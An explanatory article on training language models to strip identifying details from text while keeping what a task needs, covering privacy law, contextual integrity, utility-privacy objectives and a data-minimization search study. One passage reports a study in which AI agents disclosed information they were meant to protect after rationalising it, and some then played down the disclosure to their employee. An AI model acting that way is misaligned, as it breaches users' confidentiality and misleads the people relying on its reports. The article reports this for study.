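# Training AI models to strip identifying details while keeping what the task needs

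## What counts as an identifying detail, and what it means to strip one

Text anonymization means editing a document so that readers can no longer tell which person it is about. Archivists, courts and hospitals have long done it by hand, and software has done part of the work since the 1990s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the task more urgent because they take in large amounts of personal text and often pass it on to another model, a search engine, a log file or a public dataset. They can also do the editing, because a model that can follow the meaning of a message can judge which details the message needs to serve its purpose.

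Take an invented message to a chatbot, from an invented doctor in an invented town:

> My name is Ingrid Elvestrand. I'm 47 and the only paediatric cardiologist in Elvesund, Norway. My three-year lease began on 1 October 2025, and now my landlord wants to raise the rent by 18% from 1 January 2027. Is that allowed?

### How details point to a person

Her name is a direct identifier, a detail that singles out one person by itself. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) also counts phone numbers, email addresses and bank accounts as direct identifiers. Her age, job and town are indirect identifiers, often called "quasi-identifiers" in the literature. Many people share each of them, but together they can single someone out. The standard example is the combination of gender, birth date and postal code, which singles out between 63 and 87% of the US population,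 according to estimates cited in the TAB paper.

How much an indirect identifier reveals depends on its value as well as its type. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, a test of anonymization tools, point out that living in Rhode Island leaves fewer possible people than living in California does, and that a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to find than a 50-year-old male one. If its value is rare enough, an indirect identifier can act as a direct one. A birth date is normally indirect, but *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) notes that it can be a direct identifier within a small group. Many people are cardiologists, but the word "only", which is not a name, a number or a place, makes "the only paediatric cardiologist in Elvesund" fit just one person. The hospital's staff page would supply her name.

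Re-identification is linking a stripped text to the real person behind it, while attribute inference is guessing a personal trait, such as age, income or location, from text that does not state it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a post whose writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout and the price of karak (a spiced tea), and remembers watching the Asian Games opening ceremony in 2010 after school. The post gives no city or age, but a reader or a model can still place the writer in Doha and put the age at about 28 to 33. The doctor's message allows the same kind of inference, since deleting "47" leaves a job title that implies long training and a good income.

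Someone can learn a fact about a person without finding that person's file. Pilán and colleagues give the example of a set of court judgments in which every applicant of one nationality got the same verdict. Anyone who knows that a particular applicant of that nationality is in the set can infer that applicant's verdict.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous and minimal

A company that replaces "Ingrid Elvestrand" with "User 4471" but keeps a separate table mapping numbers to names has pseudonymized the text. The ICO's *Introduction to anonymisation*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, still counts the result as personal data because whoever holds the table can undo the change. Text is anonymized only if nobody is identifiable from it under the applicable legal test, and data protection law then stops applying to it.

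The number also leaves the rest of the message unchanged. The ICO describes a health authority that removes names and addresses from medical records. The rough dates and places of treatment, the type of treatment, and the patients' approximate ages may still be enough to work out who they are. Pilán and colleagues call removing only direct identifiers "de-identification" and reserve "anonymization" for removing everything that identifies a person, directly or in combination. Tool makers often use both words more loosely, so a product that promises anonymized text may only de-identify it.

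*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) defines data minimization as limiting the collection of personal information to what a specified purpose requires. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) writes this principle into law. Minimizing a text doesn't always make it anonymous, because a task such as booking someone a doctor's appointment may require their name. Conversely, an anonymous text may contain a lot of detail that the task doesn't need. It also matters who receives the information. According to the theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting.

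An editor, human or machine, has three basic options for each detail, which Zhou and colleagues call redact, abstract and retain. Redacting "New York" deletes it or replaces it with a placeholder such as "GEOLOCATION", abstracting it gives "a city in the U.S.", and retaining it leaves it unchanged. Some systems instead substitute a surrogate, which is a realistic but false value.

### What the rent question needs

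Limits on rent rises don't depend on the tenant's name, age or job, so all three can go, along with the "only" attached to her job. The town matters because it is in Norway, whose law governs the lease, so "Norway" can replace the town's name.

The 18% and the timing have to stay because the answer depends on both. *The Tenancy Act* (2007), the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's unofficial English translation of the Norwegian law, lets either side change the rent during a tenancy under section 4-2. The change may not exceed the movement in the price index since the parties last fixed the rent, at least a year must have passed, and the other side must get a month's written notice. Norwegian consumer prices rose 3.3% in the twelve months to August 2026, according to Regnestykket's *Husleiekalkulator*, an online rent calculator. At that pace, fifteen months of inflation would justify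 a rise of about 4%. Section 4-3 also lets the landlord reset the rent to the current level for similar homes, but only once the tenancy has run for two and a half years with no change beyond the index. The answer to the doctor is therefore no at fifteen months, though it might well be yes if she had moved in four years earlier.

Statistics Norway's *Rent calculator* is a good example of minimization. It has fields for the current rent and the date of the last adjustment, but none for information about the tenant.

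Even the exact dates can go, as long as the distance between them survives:

> I rent a home in Norway. My landlord wants to raise the rent by 18%, starting fifteen months into a three-year lease. Is that allowed?

This version seems to keep everything a lawyer or a chatbot would need. Task utility, which measures how well a model does the task using the stripped text, should be close to unchanged. Her landlord might recognise her from it, but hardly anyone else could.

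### Why a fixed list of entity types falls short

The usual way to strip text by machine is to list types of identifying detail and mask whatever matches. Named entity recognition (NER) software finds the matches by labelling the people, places, dates and organisations in a text. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lists 18 types. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model built for masking, uses eight: person, address, email, phone, URL, date, account number and "secret", which covers passwords and access keys.

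Applied to the doctor's message, such a list removes both too much and too little. It correctly removes the name. But a rule that masks every date also removes the start dates of the lease and the new rent, which are needed to tell whether the rent increase is lawful. A rule that masks every place removes "Norway" along with "Elvesund", so the chatbot has to guess which country's law applies. Age and occupation have no heading of their own among OpenAI's eight, and nobody is likely to write a heading that covers "the only". As a result, the question can't be answered, and a colleague in the doctor's small specialty could probably still identify her.

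Pilán and colleagues found the same two failures in real documents. For their benchmark of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, annotators decided which pieces of personal information had to be masked to hide the person concerned. A substantial share of what de-identification tools mask by default could have been left unmasked with no noticeable effect on the risk of re-identification. The tools also miss mentions of appearance, profession or political opinion. A longer list of categories cannot fully fix this, because there is no limit to the kinds of detail that can help identify someone.

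A longer list can also remove details the task needs. Adding "age" and "occupation" would help with the doctor's message but ruin the next one, in which somebody asks whether a 47-year-old surgeon can still join a pension scheme. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, measured how the effect of removing details depends on the user's purpose. They took 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and had an automatic rater score the chatbot's answers before and after. Removing health details lowered the score by 5.78 points when the user wanted a personal, sympathetic exchange. When the user wanted a concrete task carried out, removing health details raised the score by 0.19, which is best read as no loss, but removing details about other people and relationships lowered it by 14.25 points.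 A rule such as "always mask health information" is therefore right for some requests and damaging for others.

Tools are also weak on clues that fit no entity type. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that tools which catch a city's name do much worse with a landmark that reveals the city. One detail can also imply another. Liu and colleagues observe that "student" already implies studying, so removing the mention of studying hides little. They measured answer quality here, not an attacker's success, so the claim about privacy is a reasonable inference.

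### Where a model has to do this

People put more into a prompt than the request needs, and all of it goes to a company's servers. In *Rescriber*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) quote a request for a one-day New York itinerary that includes the writer's full street address, and a request to proofread an email that includes a colleague's work email address. Their browser extension finds such details before the message is sent. It can replace the street address with "near Central Park" and the email address with a placeholder, and the chatbot can still plan the itinerary and proofread the email. When the chatbot's reply contains a placeholder, the extension restores the original on the user's screen.

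Agents, models that act on a user's behalf, face the same problem with every tool call, a short structured request to an outside service such as a calendar, map or search engine. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The agent sends the weather service the cancer centre's name and street address, although the city would have been enough. The name doesn't match the usual patterns for personal data, but it implies a diagnosis. In a trial with 20 everyday tasks, Li and Xu found at least one unnecessary sensitive detail in 81 to 88% of tool calls under default instructions. The trial was small and its models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B) are now well behind the best ones, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. In the doctor's case, an agent that looks up the law should search for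 Norwegian limits on rent increases and leave out the rest of her message.

Summaries need even less detail. To learn what people use its chatbot for, a company would need only summaries of their conversations, such as "A tenant asks about a rent increase." Krčo and colleagues mention Clio as a tool designed to write such summaries while protecting privacy.

Transcripts are also released for research. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li drew 315 test prompts, each with at least three personal details, from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Publication is the hardest setting because nobody can recall a released file or know in advance what researchers will need from it. Someone studying Norwegian rents needs the 18%, while someone studying how doctors use chatbots needs her profession.

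### The training vocabulary

A general-purpose model can attempt all of this from a written instruction, and developers can also train a model to do it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs, in this case well-stripped versions of many messages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of outputs for the same input, with one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better one. The only difference between the two might be that one has "Norway" where the other has "Elvesund". Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't require example outputs. The model writes several versions of one message, a scoring procedure rates each, and training reinforces the versions that score above the group's average.

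Other language models often supply those ratings. An attacker model tries to guess attributes or identity from stripped text. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) instructs its attacker to infer traits such as age, income and location from meaning, context and style. It runs the attacker on both the original and the anonymized text under identical conditions, so that any drop in the attacker's success reflects the editing. Deleting everything would do best on the attacker's score alone, so developers also use a judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs for privacy or usefulness. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li use GPT-4o as the judge for open-ended requests. Once the placeholders in the answer to the stripped prompt have been filled back in, GPT-4o compares that answer with the answer to the original prompt and returns a pass or a fail.

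## Writing the rule: what identifies a person and what the task needs

In all of these training methods, whoever writes the example outputs, picks the better of two rewrites or sets up the scoring has to decide which details identify a person and which ones the task needs. Without a written rule, each annotator will decide differently and the model will learn a mixture of their opinions. Privacy law is the obvious place to start, because lawmakers have already had to answer both questions.

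### What the law asks for

The data minimization principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. According to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), people have a right to add to data about them that is too incomplete for its purpose, so removing too much can also be a fault.

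Article 5 also requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". A trainer can apply this by attaching a stated purpose to every training example. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether "fifteen months" should stay in the doctor's message.

The article doesn't settle who decides what is necessary. Shaw, who wrote a handbook for data protection officers, raises this problem about both the GDPR and the older directive, which ruled out "excessive" data. For example, the doctor may not strictly need to give the 18% figure, because "far more than inflation" leads to the same legal answer. But she does need it if she wants to know how far over the limit her landlord has gone. Only testing the answers with and without the figure can show how much it helps.

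The GDPR's test for whether information identifies a person is in its explanatory preamble. Under *GDPR Recital 26*, in DSGVO-Portal's copy, an assessor has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or by anybody else. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained the test in a July 2026 consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the chance of identifying someone doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The possible means range from reading a document to web searches and very complex analysis, and include hiring a specialist. Those who might use them include partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours, as well as investigative journalists and criminals.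 The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would bother, since motives are hard to prove and can change.

This gives a trainer a fairly good description of the attacker model. It should have a search engine, and some tests should supply the background knowledge that a colleague or neighbour would have. The draft doesn't give a numerical threshold for "insignificant", though. The EDPB expects re-identification to get easier as technology improves, and recommends repeating the assessment from time to time. So the trainer has to pick a threshold and be ready to tighten it.

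US health law lets organisations de-identify data by following a checklist or by using an expert. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (HHS, 2012) calls these methods Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes HIPAA's 18 types of identifier. The list sets exact limits, which *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Dates keep only the year, ages above 89 become "90 or older", and the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

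HIPAA doesn't apply to a tenant's question, but its list would fail on the doctor's message much as other fixed lists do. It would reduce dates to years, so the lease would start in 2025 and the new rent in 2027. The gap could then be anything from just over twelve months to almost thirty-six, too wide a range to show whether the landlord has reached the thirty months needed to reset the rent. The list would also leave in her age and job, which help identify her.

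Safe Harbor's second condition catches some of this by requiring that the organisation have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the person. Rijo gives the example of a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare condition. A Mondaq summary of the HHS guidance mentions a patient who is a former president of a state university, and explains that whether an organisation must redact details in free text depends on this knowledge. So the list gives a trainer labels that software can check, but checking the second condition requires a reader who understands the text.

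Expert Determination leaves the decision to someone with statistical expertise, who must document that the risk of re-identification is very small. This is closer to what a trained model has to do, because the expert can weigh the details together, but again the rule sets no numerical limit. Both methods leave some risk even when organisations apply them properly, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*.

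### When a placeholder is still personal data

A company that replaces the doctor's name with "User 4471" and keeps the matching table still holds personal data. If it sends the text to a recipient who has no access to the table, is the text personal data for that recipient too?

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case like this in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymized form. The court held that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for everyone, and may not be personal for a recipient who really can't identify anybody. But the SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depended on whether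 the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments.

Under the EDPB draft, if a hospital sends patient records to an independent research institute, the test is whether the institute could identify the patients. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf, the test is whether the retailer could identify the customers. The retailer can, so the agency is handling personal data. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to somebody who might be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for both of them.

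Claiming to be a mere recipient of data doesn't always work. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes a €7 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on the health data company IQVIA in September 2026. IQVIA's database covered a million patients, each with a code that never changed, and the company argued that the data was anonymous because the names had been removed. The authority disagreed because the code linked all of a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and tests to their year of birth, sex and location, which made it possible to single people out. IQVIA had also designed the whole flow of data, so it couldn't claim to be a mere recipient. The clearest failure was in the free-text fields, where doctors had typed identifying details. Nobody had checked what the software extracted from these fields, and the database held direct identifiers for 3,370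 patients.

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Stalla-Bourdillon quotes the wording in *Deja vu in data protection*. Information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person, which conflicts with the EDPB's view of later transfers. Member states rejected the new definition. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a September 2026 compromise that left the general definition unchanged but added that pseudonymized data is not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position member states agreed in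 October also keeps the definition and includes an amendment on pseudonymization. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations could begin.

Training a model towards a legal label that is still changing would be unwise. A safer target is text that doesn't identify anyone to a reader without the matching table, at least when the recipient might pass it on. The trainer's own dataset pairs each original message with its stripped version, so both normally remain personal data in the trainer's hands.

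### Who receives the message

These legal tests concern whether a recipient could identify someone. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses a separate question, whether the recipient should have the information. It describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) applies the theory to language models because people readily share a fact in one context and keep it private in another.

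Suppose the doctor now wants a law firm's chatbot to write to her landlord and object to the increase. She also wants to ask on a public forum whether the increase is legal and whether other tenants have had the same trouble. A model prepares her messages to the chatbot and the forum.

| Parameter | Legal assistant | Public forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The doctor, through the model | The doctor, through the model |
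| Recipient | A law firm acting for her | Anyone, including her landlord and colleagues |
| Whom it is about | The doctor and her landlord | The doctor and her landlord |
| Information needed | Both names, the address, exact dates, old and new rent | The country, and the rough size and timing of the increase |
| Terms | In confidence, for this dispute | None: any reader can copy and keep it |

The letter needs her name and address, so the model should pass them on. Neither the firm nor the forum needs her age or job, so the model should leave them out of both messages. The landlord's name belongs in the letter but not in the post, although the landlord isn't the user and has no say in what the model sends.

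The forum post also has to be vaguer than a question to a private chatbot. A landlord who has just asked for 18% more, fifteen months into a three-year lease, would recognise those numbers. "My landlord in Norway wants to raise the rent by far more than inflation, less than two years into the lease" fits many more tenancies and still gets the right legal answer.

Contract terms can protect data less than they appear to. According to Rijo, California's privacy law requires a business that treats data as de-identified to bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions, including a commitment not to re-identify anyone. But the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures. A model should therefore be slow to include an extra detail just because the recipient has promised to be careful with it.

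A trainer can use contextual integrity to decide what to record about each example, but not to determine which norms apply. According to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, those norms can come from social cues, regulations such as HIPAA, or non-disclosure agreements. Where none of these settles which norms apply, someone has to choose and write the choice into the rule.

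### Three ways to state the goal

Trainers also have to specify how much usefulness the model may give up for a given gain in privacy. The table below shows four rewrites of the doctor's question with invented scores. Usefulness is the quality of the answer out of 100. Risk is how many times in 100 attempts an attacker would work out who she is.

| Rewrite | What it keeps | Usefulness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
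| A | Age 47, paediatric cardiologist, western Norway, exact dates, 18% | 100 | 61 |
| B | Doctor, Norway, exact dates, 18% | 98 | 21 |
| C | Norway, fifteen months into a three-year lease, 18% | 95 | 6 |
| D | Norway, a large increase partway through a lease | 75 | 1 |

One option is to have the model pick the least risky rewrite that meets a minimum usefulness score. A minimum of 90 excludes D, so the model picks C. Another is to have it pick the most useful rewrite whose risk doesn't exceed a limit. A limit of 25 excludes A, so the model picks B. B is three points more useful than C and carries more than three times the risk, but under this rule differences in risk below the limit don't affect the choice.

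A weighted sum instead gives each rewrite a single score, usefulness minus *w* times risk, where *w* sets how much a point of risk counts. If *w* is 1, the scores are 39, 77, 89 and 74, so the model picks C. If *w* is 5, they are −205, −7, 65 and 70, so the model picks D, even though the answer to D is much worse. If *w* is below 0.05, the model picks A. The formula doesn't rule out either extreme, and few people could say in advance whether *w* should be 1 or 5.

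Weighted sums also have a less obvious flaw, which is that they can never select some rewrites that a risk limit would. For example, a fifth rewrite with a usefulness of 80 and a risk of 5 would be selected under a risk limit of 5, because it is more useful than D. It would not be selected at any value of *w*, because C scores higher whenever *w* is below 15 and D scores higher whenever *w* is above 1.25.

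The difference is greatest when the task needs the identifying detail itself, such as the patient's name when a model books a doctor's appointment. A usefulness floor makes the model send the name. A strict risk limit blocks it, so the model has to either send a request the clinic can't act on or go back to the user.

The floor seems better for a private request to a known recipient, and it most closely matches Article 5(1)(c), which requires adequate data and then no more than that. A risk limit suits publication, where nobody can take the text back, and it resembles both Recital 26 and Expert Determination. The weighted sum is attractive mainly because reinforcement learning needs a single number as its reward. Trainers who use one should still check the results against a floor or a limit.

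### What AI developers have written

OpenAI and Anthropic treat personal information largely as a matter of principle in their published documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". An earlier version, which Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, has more specific rules. It restricts sensitive personal data but allows "transformations", so a model may rework such material when the user supplies it. Stripping identifying details from a message is a transformation, so the restriction shouldn't prevent it. OpenAI is firmer about requests for information about people. According to *Privacy designed with intelligence*, the company fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even if the information is already online.

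OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, stresses good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't address. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, highlights a new section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. This matters for privacy because a detail that a user gave for one purpose can easily turn up in a message written for another. Cornelißen also quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

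Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, also relies mainly on judgement. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values for the model to weigh. It has a firmer rule that Claude should refuse to help a business collect its users' data illegally, whatever the business's instructions.

None of this determines whether a model should write "Elvesund" or "Norway". A trainer has to add that level of detail, largely through examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes many of OpenAI's new examples for having such obvious answers that they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The same criticism applies here, since a model learns more from an example in which it has to notice "the only" in front of a job title than from one in which it deletes a passport number.

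### Fixed rules, judgement and missing context

Fixed rules are easy to check, everyone can see when a model has broken one, and a model can't easily reason its way around them. But like the lists of entity types, they usually apply to types of information rather than situations. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced ConfAIde, a four-tier test of privacy reasoning. In the lowest tier, a model judges how sensitive people would consider ten types of information, such as health status or a social security number, without any context. A rule about a type of information addresses only this tier. The higher tiers add more intricate situations in which the model also has to reason about what other people know and think.

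Judgement can also fail, because a model can reason its way to a bad disclosure. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that each acted for an employee and had to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting the task done. The researchers read the full reasoning behind 38 cases in which an agent had disclosed something it should have protected. The agent had usually recognised the risk correctly and then found a reason to disclose anyway. Some agents decided, for instance, that the disclosure would protect their employee if the work went wrong later. In about five of the 38 cases, the agent then played down the disclosure when it reported to the employee. Because the sample includes only disclosures, it can't show how often agents make this mistake.

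The wording of the instructions seems to have been part of the problem. One version included a warning that a colleague could learn they are disliked. The agents were already avoiding that, but they kept revealing that their employee was unprepared, however strong the prompt was. When a prompt listed categories, they also treated the list as permission to name one of them. A rule for a stripping model should therefore describe the outcome to prevent, such as a reader working out who the person is, and make clear that any examples are only examples.

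Models make many mistakes simply because they don't know enough about the situation. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) studied how models decide whether to disclose information and found that ambiguous context is a crucial barrier to doing this well. Their framework, Camber, uses a model's explanations of its own decisions to find what the context leaves unclear, then clarifies those points. This raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. If "disclose" counts as the positive answer, precision is the share of the model's disclosures that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate disclosures that it made. The models also became less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

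These are best-case gains, and they depend on the missing context being available. A deployed model may detect that a message's intended reader is unspecified and still have no way to get that information. Missing context can also make the training data inconsistent. If one annotator imagines a lawyer reading the doctor's message and another imagines it on a public forum, they will give her name opposite labels, each correct for the audience imagined.

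The best approach is probably a few fixed rules for the details that do the most damage, judgement for everything else, and a description of the context in every example. An instruction along those lines might read:

> You will get a message, its purpose, its recipient and the terms on which the recipient gets it. Remove passwords, account numbers and names unless the purpose fails without them. Make every other detail as vague as you can while still letting the recipient do the task properly. Then read the result as a whole. If a colleague, a neighbour or a stranger with a search engine could tell who the person is, make the text vaguer, unless the task would fail. If you don't know the purpose, ask. If you don't know the recipient, ask or assume the text will become public.

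Assuming the worst about an unknown recipient will sometimes get the user a poorer answer. But the user can add a detail later, and can't take back one that has reached a public forum.

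## Finding the least information a task can run on

An instruction to make every detail as vague as the task allows is only useful if somebody knows how vague that is. This is hard to judge by intuition, because a detail that looks relevant may not change the answer. Zhou and colleagues' method strips a message in different ways, has a model answer each version, and looks for the most private version whose answer is still as good as the answer to the original message.

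### From a principle to a search

The study states the goal as a formula:

> maximize Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(*x*; *a*)); *a*)) ≥ γ

Here *x* is the message, *a* lists one action for each detail, and τ(*x*; *a*) is the message after those actions. F is the response model, and R restores the original details in its answer wherever a placeholder or a vaguer phrase stands in for them. Util scores the restored answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable score, which the researchers set at no loss of quality. Priv measures how private the stripped message is. Because F is part of the formula, each minimum applies to one message and one response model, and another chatbot might need more or less of the same message.

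GPT-4o tests usefulness on open-ended requests by grading the restored answer as pass or fail. On multiple-choice questions, the response model must pick the right option in all five attempts.

Privacy is harder to score. For a single detail, retaining it is the least private option, abstracting it is more private, and redacting it is the most private. But that ranking doesn't determine whether a message that gives the doctor's town and hides her job is more private than one that does the reverse. To compare such messages, the researchers trained a comparator, a model that reads two versions of a message and either picks the more private one or rates them equally private. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 4,840 pairs labelled by OpenAI's o3. The small model takes 0.31 seconds per comparison, against 6.37 for o3.

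At least five people also judged each of 150 other pairs. The comparator's answers matched theirs on 71% of the pairs, and on 89% of the 73 pairs where at least four-fifths of the annotators agreed. The annotators were more divided on the remaining 77 pairs, which may have no single right answer about which option is more private. More worryingly, even the best models sometimes treated a date or time as more sensitive than a name, so a search that relies on their judgements could reveal someone's name in order to hide a date.

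The search has two stages. The first looks for details that can't change. It redacts one detail, leaves everything else alone and tests the answer, then repeats the test with an abstract version of the detail in its place. If both tests fail, the search freezes the detail, keeping it in the message from then on. If only the redaction fails, the detail enters the second stage as an abstraction.

The second stage starts from the most private combination still available. If the answer fails, the search creates several new versions, each relaxing one detail by one step, from redacted to abstract or from abstract to retained. These go into a queue, which the comparator keeps in order of privacy. The search tests the version at the front, adds that version's relaxations if it fails, and stops at the first pass. If nothing passes, it returns the original message.

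### Three details, 27 combinations

Suppose an editor has already removed the doctor's name and age, replaced her town with "Norway" and kept the 18%. Three details are left, each with three possible actions, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

| Detail | Retain | Abstract | Redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her job | paediatric cardiologist | doctor | OCCUPATION |
| Start of the lease | 1 October 2025 | 2025 | DATE 1 |
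| Start of the new rent | 1 January 2027 | 2027 | DATE 2 |

The test results here are invented, but they follow from the Norwegian rules. Redacting her job passes the test. Redacting either date fails, because the chatbot can no longer tell how long the tenancy will have run. Reducing just one date to its year passes. If the lease began sometime in 2025 and the new rent starts on 1 January 2027, the gap is between 12 and 24 months. If the lease began on 1 October 2025 and the new rent starts sometime in 2027, the gap is between 15 and 27 months. Both ranges are at least a year and short of the thirty months the landlord needs to reset the rent, and 18% is too much. The search freezes nothing, but it rules out redacting either date, which leaves 12 of the 27 combinations.

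The second stage begins with her job redacted and both dates reduced to years. This fails because, as with HIPAA's list, two bare years can't show whether the landlord may reset the rent. The search can now relax the job to "doctor", restore the full start date of the lease, or restore the full start date of the new rent. Suppose the comparator ranks the version with "doctor" as the most private. That version fails too, since her job says nothing about the gap. The search next tries the version with the full date for the new rent, which passes. With the leftover placeholder tidied away, it reads:

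> I rent a home in Norway. My three-year lease began in 2025, and now my landlord wants to raise the rent by 18% from 1 January 2027. Is that allowed?

The search took nine tests, six in the first stage and three in the second. Testing fewer combinations matters more for longer messages, since ten details have 59,049 combinations.

Either date can be vague, but not both. Liu and colleagues measured this kind of interaction by removing sensitive statements in pairs. Removing a health statement together with one about interests or beliefs lowered the answer's score by 6.05 points more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Statements about behaviour and social life overlapped instead, and removing both lowered the score by 4.14 points less than the sum.

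The second stage handles the two dates because it tests whole combinations. The freezing stage can fail when details overlap. If removing one detail makes the response model's output worse only because a related detail is still there, the search freezes the first detail and never tries removing both. The result then contains more than the task needs.

### How much nine models could do without

The researchers ran the search on 533 prompts. The open-ended ones were 176 messages from ShareGPT and 139 from WildChat. The rest were multiple-choice, with 108 medical exam questions from MedQA and 110 questions about US court decisions from CaseHOLD. They tested nine response models, using the same detected details and replacements for each. For seven of these models, the table gives the shares of details that the search had redacted and retained when it stopped. It had made the rest vaguer.

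| Response model | Open-ended: redacted | Open-ended: retained | Multiple-choice: redacted | Multiple-choice: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 5.7% | 97.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 7.6% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 14.0% | 97.2% | 0.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3% | 12.2% | 96.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 18.1% | 91.7% | 3.7% |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% | 14.7% |
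| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 69.7% | 32.1% | 56.2% |

Most of these models could usually still do the task after a detail was deleted. The exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, which needed most details left unchanged.

The study didn't isolate why stronger models need less, and it calls for research on the question. The most likely explanation is that a strong model can work around gaps, while a weak model depends more on having everything stated. A strong model can treat a placeholder as a blank and write a complete letter around it, or use general knowledge and the rest of the message to fill in what is missing.

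Some of the difference, though, may come from randomness in the models' answers. A small model's answers can vary a lot between runs, so an edited prompt may fail the comparison regardless of the edit. The search would then keep details that the model never used. Size also doesn't fully explain the difference, since Exaone Deep 32B needed more information than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

If the minimum depends on the response model, a trainer may need separate labels for each one. The researchers checked this by comparing each model's redactions with GPT-5's, dividing the number of details that both redacted by the number that at least one redacted. On ShareGPT, the overlap was 0.85 for GPT-4.1, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 0.85 is a bit less impressive than it looks, because two models that each redacted more than 80% of details at random would already overlap by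 about 0.73. Abstractions, the details that the search only made vaguer, overlapped far less, at 0.26 or below on the same dataset. A trainer can probably reuse redaction labels across capable models but should recheck the abstractions.

### What an attacker could guess back

Removing a detail only works if nobody can infer it from the remaining text. To test this, the researchers gave two attacker models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini Flash 1.5, the minimized prompts and a list of the replacements, and asked them for one guess at each original detail. The attackers recovered between 2.7% (MedQA) and 7.7% (WildChat) of redacted details, and between 5.6% (MedQA) and 14.9% (ShareGPT) of abstracted ones. GPT-5 did no better on its own minimized ShareGPT prompts, recovering 2.0% of redacted details and 12.7% of abstracted ones.

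In a second test, the attackers knew only which types of detail to look for, and tried to guess them from both the original and the minimized text. On WildChat, their first guess was right for 90.3% of names in the originals and for none in the minimized versions. Their success rate fell from 89.8% to 2.2% for locations and from 85.4% to 8.0% for occupations. After minimization, they still guessed 14% of locations correctly in CaseHOLD and 12% of genders in MedQA, where the surrounding facts of a case can reveal them.

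These results favour redaction, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to abstraction. The search tends to use abstraction where redaction would have broken the task, so the abstracted details may be more closely tied to the rest of the message and easier to guess however they are hidden.

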